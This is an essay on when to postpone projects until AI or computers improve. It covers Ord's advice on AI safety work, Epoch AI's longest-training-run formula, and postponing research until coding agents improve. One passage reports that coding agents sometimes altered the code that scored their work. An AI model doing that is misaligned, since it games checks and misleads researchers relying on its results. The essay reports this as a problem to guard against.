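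Course setting, in contrast, is worth more the sooner it happens. If a movement is training specialists for one particular risk when it needs generalists, each year of delay adds more people with the wrong training. Self-improvement also belongs early, because a student who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than one who takes it at 50. Ord counts only lasting gains that take little effort to maintain, including changes that make an organisation more efficient or less likely to collapse. In 2026 he made the related point that researchers who delegate a four-hour task to AI miss the understanding they would have gained by doing it themselves (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

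Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money from an hour's work, invested at a few percent a year above inflation, would buy about two hours of work after two or three decades. Persuading other people to join a movement could produce much more, and Ord thought an early hour of this could well produce a hundred later ones. He warned that a movement that grows too fast might change its values or collapse.

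His last consideration is serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Research in which each step depends on the one before may also need an early start, since adding people at the end won't shorten it much. Ord was least sure about this consideration. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, so they give only weak reason to begin decades ahead. Bostrom describes a case that could take longer. If a future weapon made every war a threat to civilisation, people might need many years of experience to learn how to avoid war, and being cleverer might not replace that experience.

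Ord thought it "quite plausible" that direct research done now was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Better tools were just one of his reasons, so the original wait calculation accounts for only part of the factor of ten. He also thought an hour spent on growth or course setting now could produce ten times as much value. If both comparisons are with an hour of direct research done later, an hour of growth or course setting now could be worth more than a hundred hours of direct research now.

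Ord acknowledged that these are guesses. His division between kinds of work is also hard to test. He accepted that some early research helps show whether a risk is real, earn academic respect or raise funds, but he counted those benefits as course setting and growth. Almost any early research that proved valuable could be reclassified this way.

### A rule for postponing a project

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, offers a simpler test. A project can wait if

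date the tool arrives + time the job then takes < date people need the result

The post's example is Project Uranus, a study of how best to exploit that planet's natural resources. The study would take five years with today's methods, and nobody can use the answer until spacecraft are good enough to go there. The post gives no other figures, so suppose that a suitable AI arrives in 10 years and does the study in six months, and that mining could begin in 50 years. A group that starts now would have its answer after 5 years and a group that waits for the AI would have it after 10.5, but neither could use it until year 50. Waiting would therefore save four and a half years of work without delaying the mining.

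The group should start now under the finish-time test, because waiting delays the answer by five and a half years. The rule is a version of the effort test whose deadline is the date the answer is needed.

Project Uranus can apply the rule without knowing when the tool will arrive. The group can wait until year 45 and, if no suitable AI has appeared, do the five years of work by hand. To plan this, it has to know when people will need the answer and how long the slow method takes. It also needs people in year 45 who still know how to do the work, which is not guaranteed if everyone has been waiting for AI.

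When the research is needed may also depend on the tool. AI that can study Uranus might also design better spacecraft, so mining could begin in year 12 instead of year 50. Waiting would still work, with 18 months to spare, because the same AI could do the study.

For the control problem, the same dependence rules out waiting. People need a solution before superintelligence exists, so superintelligence would arrive too late to help find one, however quickly it works. Weaker AI might still arrive in time. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed a plan to use early transformative AI on the problems it creates. The leading AI companies essentially plan to do the same, by moving much of their AI labour to safety once AI starts automating AI research. Until then, people should concentrate on work that inherently takes a long time, which is close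 to Ord's point about serial depth.

The assumption of a single date of use is a bigger problem, as the post acknowledges. Most research is of some use as soon as it is finished. Suppose the Uranus study also helped astronomers from the day it was complete. Waiting would still save 4.5 years of work, but astronomers would lose 5.5 years of use. The group should then wait only if a year of that use is worth less than about ten months of its work.

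### Planning for an unknown deadline

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied to Ord that an uncertain deadline is a reason to do more direct work early. If AI comes late, many other people will have had time to work on its safety. If it comes soon, only people working now can help, and each contributes a larger share of the total effort.

To model this, he assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so one more unit of work raises it by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total. An extra year of research is worth ten times as much on top of 100 years of work as on top of 1,000.

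Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The relative value of work aimed at early AI is

(relative probability) × (relative usefulness of work done now) × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early)

He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as extra work on late AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely. A second model counted only growth, assuming that extra work now attracts proportionally more work in future. In that model, work aimed at late AI was worth about one and a half times as much as work aimed at early AI.

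The inputs were very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest estimates for the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion. The reasoning behind the model is more reliable than the factor of three, because it requires only that extra work has diminishing returns and that more people will work on the problem if there is more time.

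### Ord's advice in 2026

Ord's advice in 2014 depended on human-level AI being decades away. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median for a group of leading AI researchers was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, and he recommended spending the first decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more direct research after that.

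In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gave 2038 as his own median for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that was doubling the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. This is a more demanding milestone than human-level AI, but the two dates are only two years apart. The time left has changed far more, from about 26 years to 12. Ord's first decade ended in 2024, so under his original schedule, a shift towards direct research is already due.

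A shorter wait also weakens the case for growth. A movement has to grow by 14% to 20% a year for 25 to 35 years to turn one hour of recruiting into a hundred hours. At those rates, one hour becomes only about five to nine hours after 12 years, and about two hours after five years.

Growth did work in some cases. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined. Ord also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked these successes in hindsight, so they don't show how often such efforts succeed. A curator reposted the 2014 essay, originally from the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether the movement had spent the past decade well. One reader replied that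 people had repeatedly taken talent and money away from projects that were growing.

Nobody can set a schedule by the new dates with much confidence. Ord's 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. Early in 2026, Wiblin recorded a video about why many experts had come to expect human-level AI later than they had a year before. By the time he released it, opinion was already moving back, as Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

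Ord recommends preparing for the whole range. He compares this to living in a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, even though they might not be ready in time. He told Wiblin that no single person has to do both, as long as somebody is working on each.

Ord applies this to his own work with the example of a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then. Even if AI's arrival made the book worthless, the book would keep 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. He also accepts that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, which makes direct work more valuable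 today. He thinks this can sometimes outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

A reader who replied to *broad timelines*, the forum copy of the essay, thought most people should plan for AI that comes soon. The reader estimated a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and a 25% chance within two and a half. The reader argued that people can tailor their work more closely to a world that resembles today's, and that most of this work would still be useful if AI came later. If the five-year figure is right and the book is useless after that, the book has to be twice as good as the quick project.

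## AI training runs and upgrading in mid-project, 2022 to 2025

Companies that train AI models face a choice much like Ord's between a book and a quick project. A long training run gives the computers more time to work but ties the company to the chips and methods it had at the start, while a shorter run that begins later can use better ones. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI modeled this choice as a wait calculation with a deadline.

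A training run produces a model by feeding it data and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, that teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

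A training run has no set end, unlike a simulation, which ends at its last step. A model usually keeps improving with more training, so the developer decides when to stop. The developer can also finish the same amount of computation sooner by using more chips.

### Deriving the longest run

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible AI model by a deadline T. The developer buys chips at time S and runs them until T. The goal is to do as much work as possible by a fixed date, whereas in the 1999 model it was to finish a fixed amount of work as early as possible.

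If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total computation is proportional to

e^(gS)·(T − S)

The first factor is the efficiency of the chips at the start date and the second is the running time. Changing the start date changes the total at the rate

e^(gS)·[g(T − S) − 1]

which is zero when T − S = 1/g. The best run therefore lasts exactly the break-even length of the 1999 model, and the deadline has no effect on it. A developer with a deadline in 2040 should train for as long as one with a deadline in 2030, but start ten years later. If the deadline is already closer than 1/g, the developer should start now.

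If a run would last 100 weeks, each week of delay shortens it by 1%, so waiting a week is worthwhile only if tools improve by more than 1% in that week.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of 1.32 times a year, or g = 0.281. On hardware alone, the longest worthwhile run is 1/0.281, or about 3.6 years. Algorithms were improving too. An earlier study of image recognition had found that the computation needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years, which is 1.7 times a year, or g = 0.541. Because the two gains multiply, their continuous rates add:

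1/(0.281 + 0.541) = 1.22 years

or just under 15 months. Budgets were growing faster still, by about 2.8 times a year, and a developer who expects more money next year has another reason to wait.

| What improves with time | Chips added during the run? | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | no | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | no | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | no | 9.1 months |
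| Hardware, algorithms and budget | no | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budget | yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | yes | 10.2 months |

In the last two rows, the developer spends new money on extra chips during the run. Growing budgets then give no reason to delay the start, because the run benefits from them anyway. But the algorithm stays fixed from the first day, which lowers the limit from 3.6 years to 10.2 months. Epoch AI added that case in May 2026.

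In 2025 Epoch AI updated the calculation for hardware and algorithms. It now put hardware gains at 1.35 times a year and algorithmic gains at 3 times:

1/(ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 0.715 years

The estimate is 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The update left out growing budgets because Epoch AI thought developers could add chips during a run with some engineering effort.

### How fast the methods improve

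The new estimate for algorithms accounts for almost all of the drop from 15 months to 9, but algorithmic progress is also the hardest rate to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post whose author disclaims expertise in training, disputes the estimate of 3 times a year. It argues that the core learning method improved less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year, excluding the original switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If algorithms improved by 1.3 times a year, the longest worthwhile run would be 21 months.

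The post mainly argues that the advantage of transformers over older designs grows with model size. Epoch AI's method therefore records continuing progress as models get larger, even if nobody improves the algorithm. This matters for the wait calculation because a developer who already uses a transformer gets that gain by building a larger model, without waiting.

But 30% is too low for a developer choosing a start date, because it excludes better training data and adjustments to particular hardware, which the post counts separately. A developer who waits can benefit from both. The relevant rate is probably between the two estimates, which would put the longest run between 9 and 21 months.

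Individual developers can also move much faster than the average. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company used about a fiftieth of the computation to match the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, at predicting unseen code. A group that starts with such a method can easily overtake one that started earlier without it. But Magic achieved this by working on its method, and a competitor that simply waited would not have it.

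Developers do much of this work before a big run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on the need to get the algorithm right before spending heavily on a run. Developers therefore spend part of the wait improving their tools, so the delay is less idle than the astronomers' two years at the beach.

Progress may also have sped up recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how badly its pretrained models predict text from its own codebase. The error measure fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact.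 Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. Another explanation is that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models and then applied two years of research at once.

These figures can't go straight into the formula, because a sevenfold change in the error trend is not a sevenfold change in g. A rise in g would shorten the best run. When growth is uneven, the best length is one divided by the growth rate on the start date, so doubling the 2025 rate would cut the limit from 8.6 months to 4.3.

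### What actual runs look like

In 2023, a student mentored by Epoch AI researchers tested the 2022 model against records of real training runs. The dataset had 746 runs, but most lacked a recorded length, and only 95 were usable for most of the tests. The longest run took six months, which ruled out the strictest version of the limit, by then 5.4 months, but was consistent with the others.

The student also checked whether developers seemed to be making the trade-off. If they were, the longer runs in a given year should tend to use less efficient chips, because they had to start earlier. This pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs. On average, developers used chips that had been on sale for two and a half years, which roughly halved the computing power they got per dollar. Restricting the data to longer or larger runs made little difference.

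Developers who answered the student's questions said they could not predict progress well enough to plan around it. New chips come out only every year or two, so waiting a few weeks usually doesn't get them better hardware. The student was more than 95% confident that the model misdescribed how developers had chosen run lengths, but still found its limits on run length plausible.

Epoch AI replied that the argument was sound as an upper limit, but that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. This reply abandons the 2022 report's claim that the most efficient developers would roughly follow the formula even without planning to, because competitors who trained for much longer or shorter would fall behind. The largest runs since then also count against that claim. The table uses Epoch AI's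 list of training times.

| Model | Published | Training time | Computation compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 1 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 68 times |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 160 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 120 times |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 1,100 times |

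Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 in slightly less time. The difference came from more and faster chips.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found that training times for the largest language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027. But the table shows no growth after 2023. At 1.4-fold a year, a training time of 95 days when GPT-4 was trained would have grown to about 180 days by the time of Grok 3. Evidence for 2026 is thin, but the forum user gw wrote in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months.

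A few runs have lasted much longer. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days in a project published in 2019, longer than both the student's six-month maximum and the current 8.6-month limit. OpenAI Five was not a language model, and the formula's limit applies only to developers who want the most computation by a deadline.

Three-month runs also make sense if the chips have other uses. At the 2025 rates, counting improvements in algorithms, a three-month run achieves about two thirds as much by the deadline as an 8.6-month run with the same budget. In the model, the chips have no value outside the run, but a company that already owns them can use the other five and a half months for experiments or for serving customers. A company that rents chips has even more reason to wait and then use many at once, though it is limited by how many it can rent and how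 much of the training must be done in sequence.

Delays hurt these companies' competitive position. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended), not to get faster chips.

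### Upgrading for free

In both the 1999 model and the simplest version of Epoch AI's, the worker chooses tools once, at the start, but many projects can change tools along the way. The Human Genome Project, for example, began in 1990, and in 1998 Craig Venter founded a company to overtake it with newer technology. The project sped up by adopting newer technology too, and both had a first draft at about the same time.

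Suppose that the group with the 100-month simulation can move it to the newest machine at every moment, without paying or losing any time. If today's speed is 1, the speed after t months is e^(gt). A job of length N that starts after a delay s finishes at the time T when the work done adds up to N:

(e^(gT) − e^(gs))/g = N

Solving for T gives

T = (1/g)·ln(gN + e^(gs))

If the group starts at once, s is zero and the job finishes at

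(1/g)·ln(1 + gN)

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, upgrading in mid-project cuts the 100-month job to 41 months. That is 20 months sooner than with the best single delay, which gives a finish at month 61. Upgrading also helps with short jobs, cutting a 12-month job to just under 10 months.

Under the finish-time test, the group no longer has any reason to wait, because e^(gs) rises with s and so any delay makes the result later. Work done today reduces the amount left for future machines, and the group can still use those machines after it starts.

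But the cost of waiting is small at first. Each month of delay postpones the finish by

e^(gs)/(gN + e^(gs)) months

For the 100-month job, skipping the first month of work delays the result by only about 0.2 months, or six days. If the group starts immediately, it does 15% of the job in the first 12 months and 47% in the last 12.

| Start | Finish | Time spent running |
|---|---|---|
| now | month 41 | 41 months |
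| month 12 | month 44 | 32 months |
| month 24 | month 48 | 24 months |
| month 35 | month 53 | 18 months |

The effort test can therefore still favour a long delay. If each month of running counts as much as k months of lateness, the weighted total of running time and lateness is lowest when the group waits (1/g)·ln(kgN). With k = 1, this is 35 months, the same wait as in the 1999 model. In that model the wait brought the finish forward by 39 months, but with mid-project upgrades it delays the finish by 12 months and saves 23 months of running.

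The group should start at once if k is below 1/(gN), which is 0.26 for this job. This means that it would rather run the machine for an extra month than get the result eight days later. A computer that would otherwise sit idle easily meets this condition, but work done by people often doesn't, because they have other things to do with the month.

### What it costs to switch

Upgrades are rarely free, and a group that can afford only one machine cannot replace it every month. Sevilla and colleagues point out that the option to upgrade is worthless with a fixed budget. The developer should spend the whole budget on the date when it will buy the most computation before the deadline. Free upgrading is more like renting a machine at a fixed monthly rate and getting a faster one each year. Starting early then means paying more months of rent.

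If the group with the 100-month job can afford two machines, it should start now, switch after 33 months to one 3.6 times as fast, and finish at month 52. This single upgrade captures almost half of the gain from continuous upgrading. The plan would still beat the best single delay if moving the job took less than about nine months.

How much of the early work carries over to the new machine matters more. If half of it does, the group finishes at month 56. If none does, the group has to start again after 33 months of running and finishes at month 61 at the earliest, the same as if it had waited.

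Both situations occur in AI training. A developer can save a model's weights and the other numbers the training method needs, move them to new chips and continue. Large runs stop often anyway. While training its OPT model, Meta could not keep 128 linked machines running for more than a day or two without a failure. Moving to different hardware can still take time, and some developers told the student in 2023 that such a change had lengthened GPT-4's training.

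A new algorithm is harder to introduce midway through a training run, because it may require a different kind of model that has to be trained from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this could slow progress if AI did all the research on improving AI. In its simple model, AI software improves without limit after about 5 months if every improvement takes effect at once, and after about 16 months if developers have to keep retraining. Those figures assume that the first training run takes 100 days. If it takes 30 days, retraining makes the process about twice as long instead of three times. Real software would reach some limit, and Forethought calls the research rough, but the comparison shows that ignoring retraining can change an estimate considerably.

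Forethought also expects developers to shorten their runs as progress speeds up, in line with the 1/g rule. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. On Forethought's central estimate, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because developers use one doubling to halve the length of the run.

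Developers can improve a model they have already pretrained through later stages of training and by teaching it to reason at length before answering, so the computation used for pretraining is not lost. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's measure of pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from these methods.

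## Advice to postpone research projects until AI improves, from 2024

As AI models kept improving, people outside AI companies began to ask whether they should postpone their own work until the next model came out. In 2024 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, applied the wait calculation to everyday projects such as writing a novel, building software for a company or publishing an academic paper. His essay opens with the trip to Barnard's Star and then describes two of his own projects that he thinks he could have postponed.

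One project was a game that Mollick made with the board game designer Justin Gary to take teams through inventing something. Teams often came up with a dozen or more good ideas in an hour, and the two men were discussing an improved version when OpenAI released GPT-4. Mollick then wrote instructions that take the AI through similar steps without any people, and it produces a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. The other project was Wharton Interactive, where his team had spent nearly a decade making games that teach business skills, and software for building more of them. By 2024 he could use a written prompt to do much of what that software did.

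Neither example passes the finish-time test. People were playing the games before the AI versions existed, so waiting would have saved Mollick a lot of work but would not have delivered anything sooner. He also admits that his team could not have built the AI versions without first learning to make such games by hand.

He suggests that anyone planning a project estimate how long it will take, how much AI could improve in that time, and how much time the better AI would save. Waiting may make sense if it would save more time than it takes. He also suggests asking whether AI will soon do the whole job or change what the job is for. He thinks people need at least ten hours of real work with current models before they can answer these questions.

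Mollick warns that people who wait don't learn, and that they may lose the motivation to do anything if they expect AI to do it eventually. They may also be wrong about how fast AI will improve. He says he wouldn't let a calculation that favored waiting stop him from doing something he wanted to do.

### Delaying engineering-heavy research

A January 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, gave firmer advice. Its author, an AI safety researcher, made a New Year's resolution not to work on any bigger project without a clear reason to do it now. AI agents could already do coding tasks that would take a machine-learning researcher up to two hours, and he expected them to improve quickly. He had seen much less progress in skills such as coming up with ideas. He therefore advised researchers with more ideas than time to write their ideas down and postpone the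 ones that need a lot of programming until an agent can do the coding.

He then checked whether he had started his own 2024 papers at the right time.

| Paper | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to extract part of a commercial language model | right time | researchers should usually report a security flaw at once |
| A survey of open problems in AI safety | right time | other researchers use it as a reference |
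| Data from a contest to attack and defend language models | too early | the models in the contest were soon out of date |
| How language models refuse requests | right time | other teams built on it |
| Consistency tests for AI forecasters | too early | AI forecasters were not yet good enough for the tests to be of much use |

He concludes that half of the papers were mistimed, although he clearly judges only two of the five that way. Slow programming was only part of the problem with those two. The contest data depended on models that people soon stopped using, and the forecasting tests were for systems that barely existed. A researcher could have spotted both problems without forecasting coding speed.

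The audit also leaves out competition, as he acknowledges. Another group independently did much of the same work as the first paper and published it a week later. By Bostrom's measure, the overlapping work was valuable only for making the results available a week sooner.

The post suggests that researchers assume total coding time halves every year and, before starting a project, explain why they need to do it this year rather than in two years, with a quarter of the engineering time. At that rate, waiting lets a paper finish sooner only if it would need more than about 17 months of coding today. Any other work takes just as long whatever the delay, so it doesn't affect the best start date. Most papers need far less than 17 months of coding, so they would finish soonest if started now. The table shows a paper with six months of coding, leaving out the other work.

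| Start | Coding time | Coding finished |
|---|---|---|
| now | 6 months | month 6 |
| in one year | 3 months | month 15 |
| in two years | 1.5 months | month 25.5 |

The case for delay therefore depends on the effort test. Waiting one year saves three months of work but delays the paper by nine months. Waiting a second year saves only six more weeks and delays the paper by another ten and a half months, so the two-year delay in the post is a much worse trade-off than a one-year delay.

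For this paper, even a short delay is worthwhile only if saving a month of the researcher's time matters more than finishing about two months sooner. A researcher with many other good projects may easily meet that condition, provided nobody is waiting for the result.

As exceptions, the post recommends immediate work on security flaws that attackers might find first, problems that are holding up other research, and projects that teach skills AI won't soon replace. It also recommends studies of current AI systems that could influence a debate already under way, and demonstrations that open a new line of research. Because these two kinds of work need time to spread, it recommends them only to researchers who have the standing, or a concrete plan, to reach the right people.

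### Choosing what to do first

A researcher who postpones one project usually works on another. *Automating AI Safety* (2025), a post by researchers who had tested coding agents on safety research, compares finishing one big project in seven months with doing ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two. The second schedule finishes the big project only a month later and also completes the ten small ones.

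This example assumes that the big project becomes three and a half times as fast in six months, which is much faster progress than halving coding time each year. At the slower rate, the big project would still take about five months if left until last, and it would take 11 months to finish everything. Doing the big project first would give the same total, because the small projects would then benefit from better tools. The order matters only if AI speeds up some projects more than others, in which case researchers should start with the work it will speed up least. For example, if the small projects involved no coding and always took six months, the total would be 11 months with the small projects first and 13 months with them last.

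Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical tasks in alignment research within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. These tasks include running a standard set of tests on a new model and implementing a method from a paper. He expected AI to help much less with turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it. He thought AI might double a researcher's speed at this kind of work, with no larger jump for 18 months. He recommended that funders stop paying for people whose main job is implementation and instead support researchers with good judgment.

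Africa calls the quantitative evidence about formulating questions "thin" and warns that a new way to check such work could suddenly make it much easier to automate. Another safety researcher reached a similar view about his own work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He thought AI could later do many of the experiments, but that people might first have to decide what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour. He doubted that anyone could decide this well without running some experiments now, and he didn't trust his forecasts enough to change his plans completely.

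The time that AI saves may also change how thoroughly people do their research. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, model a researcher who repeatedly looks for a promising project, does the minimum needed to publish it, and then decides how much more to improve it. If v is the most that a project could be worth and u(t) is the share of that value obtained after t hours of development, the researcher should stop when

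v·u′(t) = λ

The left side is the value of another hour on this paper, and λ is the researcher's average gain per hour across many projects. Faster tools raise λ because the researcher could get more done on other projects. If AI speeds up the search for projects or chores such as formatting, researchers stop earlier and publish less thorough papers. Papers become more thorough only if AI speeds up the work of improving them.

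The model isn't based on data, and it assumes that AI adds no errors and that journals and universities don't change their rules. But it is consistent with a remark by the LessWrong author, who thought a quick 15-page version of his 56-page paper on AI forecasters might have been a better use of his time.

### What early work adds

People replying to this kind of advice often object that it treats early work as a slower way to get the same result. One LessWrong user wrote that before starting almost any project of more than a couple of months, he now asks whether AI will get the result first. A commenter answered that the early part of a project is often mainly a way to collect information, which may show that the project isn't worth doing, by people or by AI.

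Readers of Mollick's essay pointed out that a project on Earth differs from a starship. Travellers can't install a new engine after they leave, but a team can switch to a new AI model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. In the upgrading model, waiting doesn't lead to an earlier finish if upgrades are easy. The LessWrong author accepts that research projects can change tools fairly easily, especially if AI can rewrite the old code, but he still wants to postpone some of them to save work.

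As a compromise, a novelist who replied to Mollick had stopped writing scenes six months earlier and begun working out the plot, themes and characters' histories instead. He expected a later model to write good scenes from this material, but thought AI was much further from keeping a plot coherent over 100,000 words. If no better model appeared, he would use GPT-4.

This preparation can also make the later tool work better. *Automating AI Safety* reports that coding agents made small mistakes with popular software but badly misunderstood the specialised packages that safety researchers use. It suggests having agents try real tasks with a package and record their mistakes in a guide for later agents. It also recommends setting up experiments in advance, with files that the agent can't change, because agents sometimes altered the code that scored their work. Even a much better AI would take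 time to fit into real projects, so the paper recommends that researchers start building these tools now.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), a post by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, compares two models of how human work and later AI work combine. In the additive model, solving a problem takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's research, so the more they understand, the more they gain from the AI's work.

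Suppose that people do 10 units of work before capable AI arrives, and that AI then contributes 1,000. Under the additive model, the total is 1,010, and one more unit of human work raises it by 0.1%. Under the multiplicative model, the total is 10 × 1,000, and one more unit raises it by 10%. Someone who accepts the additive model can therefore leave nearly everything to AI, but the multiplicative model gives people a strong reason to build up expertise first.

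One reader's experience fits the multiplicative view. He could get useful answers from language models only about things he almost knew already, because he had to recognise several convincing wrong answers before he got a right one. Another reader doubted that human expertise would hold back AI research for long. He thought the greater obstacle would be using the most powerful models safely, so he recommended research on supervising AI, which would help with other people's problems as well as one's own.

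Under the multiplicative model, people need expertise only by the time AI can use it, so the model doesn't show that they must start today. But expertise takes years to build and nobody knows when AI will be able to use it, so waiting until the last moment is risky. The model also becomes less plausible as AI gets better at choosing and checking its own research.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that research can be useful even if people cannot finish it before AI takes over. A half-developed theory gives later AI a direction to follow, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study. One critic thought that a short deadline still made such research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on current AI systems or policy. The critic also worried that a flawed theory could mislead the AI. Another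 reader pointed out that the groundwork is wasted unless someone who controls enough AI decides to continue it.

The argument for starting now is stronger when the data takes years to collect. A commenter gave the example of ageing research, much of which tracks very slow changes in the body. A later AI could analyse the records quickly, but it couldn't measure the same people ten years earlier.

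### When hard projects become easier

Eric Drexler, in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, argues that as AI makes research easier, people should choose projects more for their importance and less for their ease, because "the hardness is temporary but the importance isn't." He expects AI to cut the months of expert work needed to combine many components into one system, so he thinks it makes less sense to spend resources on small improvements to methods with obvious limits.

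This depends on AI helping more with hard projects than with easy ones. Suppose an important project is worth 10 units and takes 20 months, while a minor one is worth 3 units and takes 2 months. The minor project is worth three times as much per month of work. If AI makes both ten times faster, that ratio stays the same. But if AI cuts the important project to 2 months and the minor one only to 1, the important project is worth 5 units a month and the minor one 3. Drexler expects differences in difficulty to narrow in this way.

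Drexler doesn't advise waiting until the hard project becomes easy. He compares new capabilities to gates that open only for people already pushing on them. A team may need just one more improvement to succeed, and it can find this out only by trying. He gives no data for this claim, but it identifies a real difference from the 1999 model. A research team may have nothing like the price list that the astronomers could use to decide when to start.

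One commenter on the LessWrong post about delay suggested that the same reasoning might imply that researchers should speed up AI itself, since the most useful work before the best date to launch a starship is building better engines. Another preferred to prepare for a concentrated effort on safety just before AI becomes too strong to control, but feared that people would misjudge the moment and start too late.

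### Waiting when progress might stop

All these plans assume that AI will keep improving. The 100-month simulation shows how much certainty a long wait requires. If computing speed keeps doubling every 18 months, a group that waits 35 months finishes at month 61. If growth stops on the first day, the group still has 100 months of computing to do after its wait and finishes at month 135. Let p be the chance that growth continues. On average, waiting beats an immediate start, which finishes at month 100, if

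61p + 135(1 − p) < 100

which requires p to be above 35/74, or about 47%.

The group could check after six months instead of committing to the whole wait in advance. If computers have not improved by then, it could start immediately and finish at month 106. With this check, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of continued growth is above 13%.

| Plan | Finish if growth continues | Finish if growth has stopped | Average at even odds | Chance of growth needed |
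|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | month 100 | month 100 | month 100 | |
| Wait 35 months regardless | month 61 | month 135 | month 98 | 47% |
| Wait, but check at month 12 | month 61 | month 112 | month 86.5 | 24% |
| Wait, but check at month 6 | month 61 | month 106 | month 83.5 | 13% |
| Start now, and start again in month 35 if growth continues | month 61 | month 100 | month 80.5 | any |

Growth could also stop partway through the wait, which would do less harm. If computers improve for 12 months and the group takes another six to notice that the improvement has stopped, it starts at month 18 and finishes at month 81.

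The plan in the last row never finishes later than the others, but it needs money for a second machine and may throw away 35 months of computing. That makes it a poor plan for an astronomer with one grant. It suits a researcher who pays for AI by the month and loses little money by dropping an early attempt, as long as the attempt takes little of their own time.

Checking works only if the group can tell that growth has stopped. New chips come out every year or two, so six months without improvement might be normal. Someone who is waiting for better AI can at least try each new model on a small part of the postponed project.

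Tewari (2026), who works at a venture capital firm, adds a small trial to this kind of model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. In the model, a company can install AI now, wait a period to see how much AI improves, or run a limited pilot while it waits. Suppose AI would earn the company 1 unit per period today and cost 1.5 units to install. In the next period, AI will earn either 1 unit or 3, with equal probability.

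If the company waits, it installs AI only in the good case, where it gains 1.5, so waiting is worth 0.75 on average. If it installs AI now, the result depends on how much of the later improvement the installed system can use:

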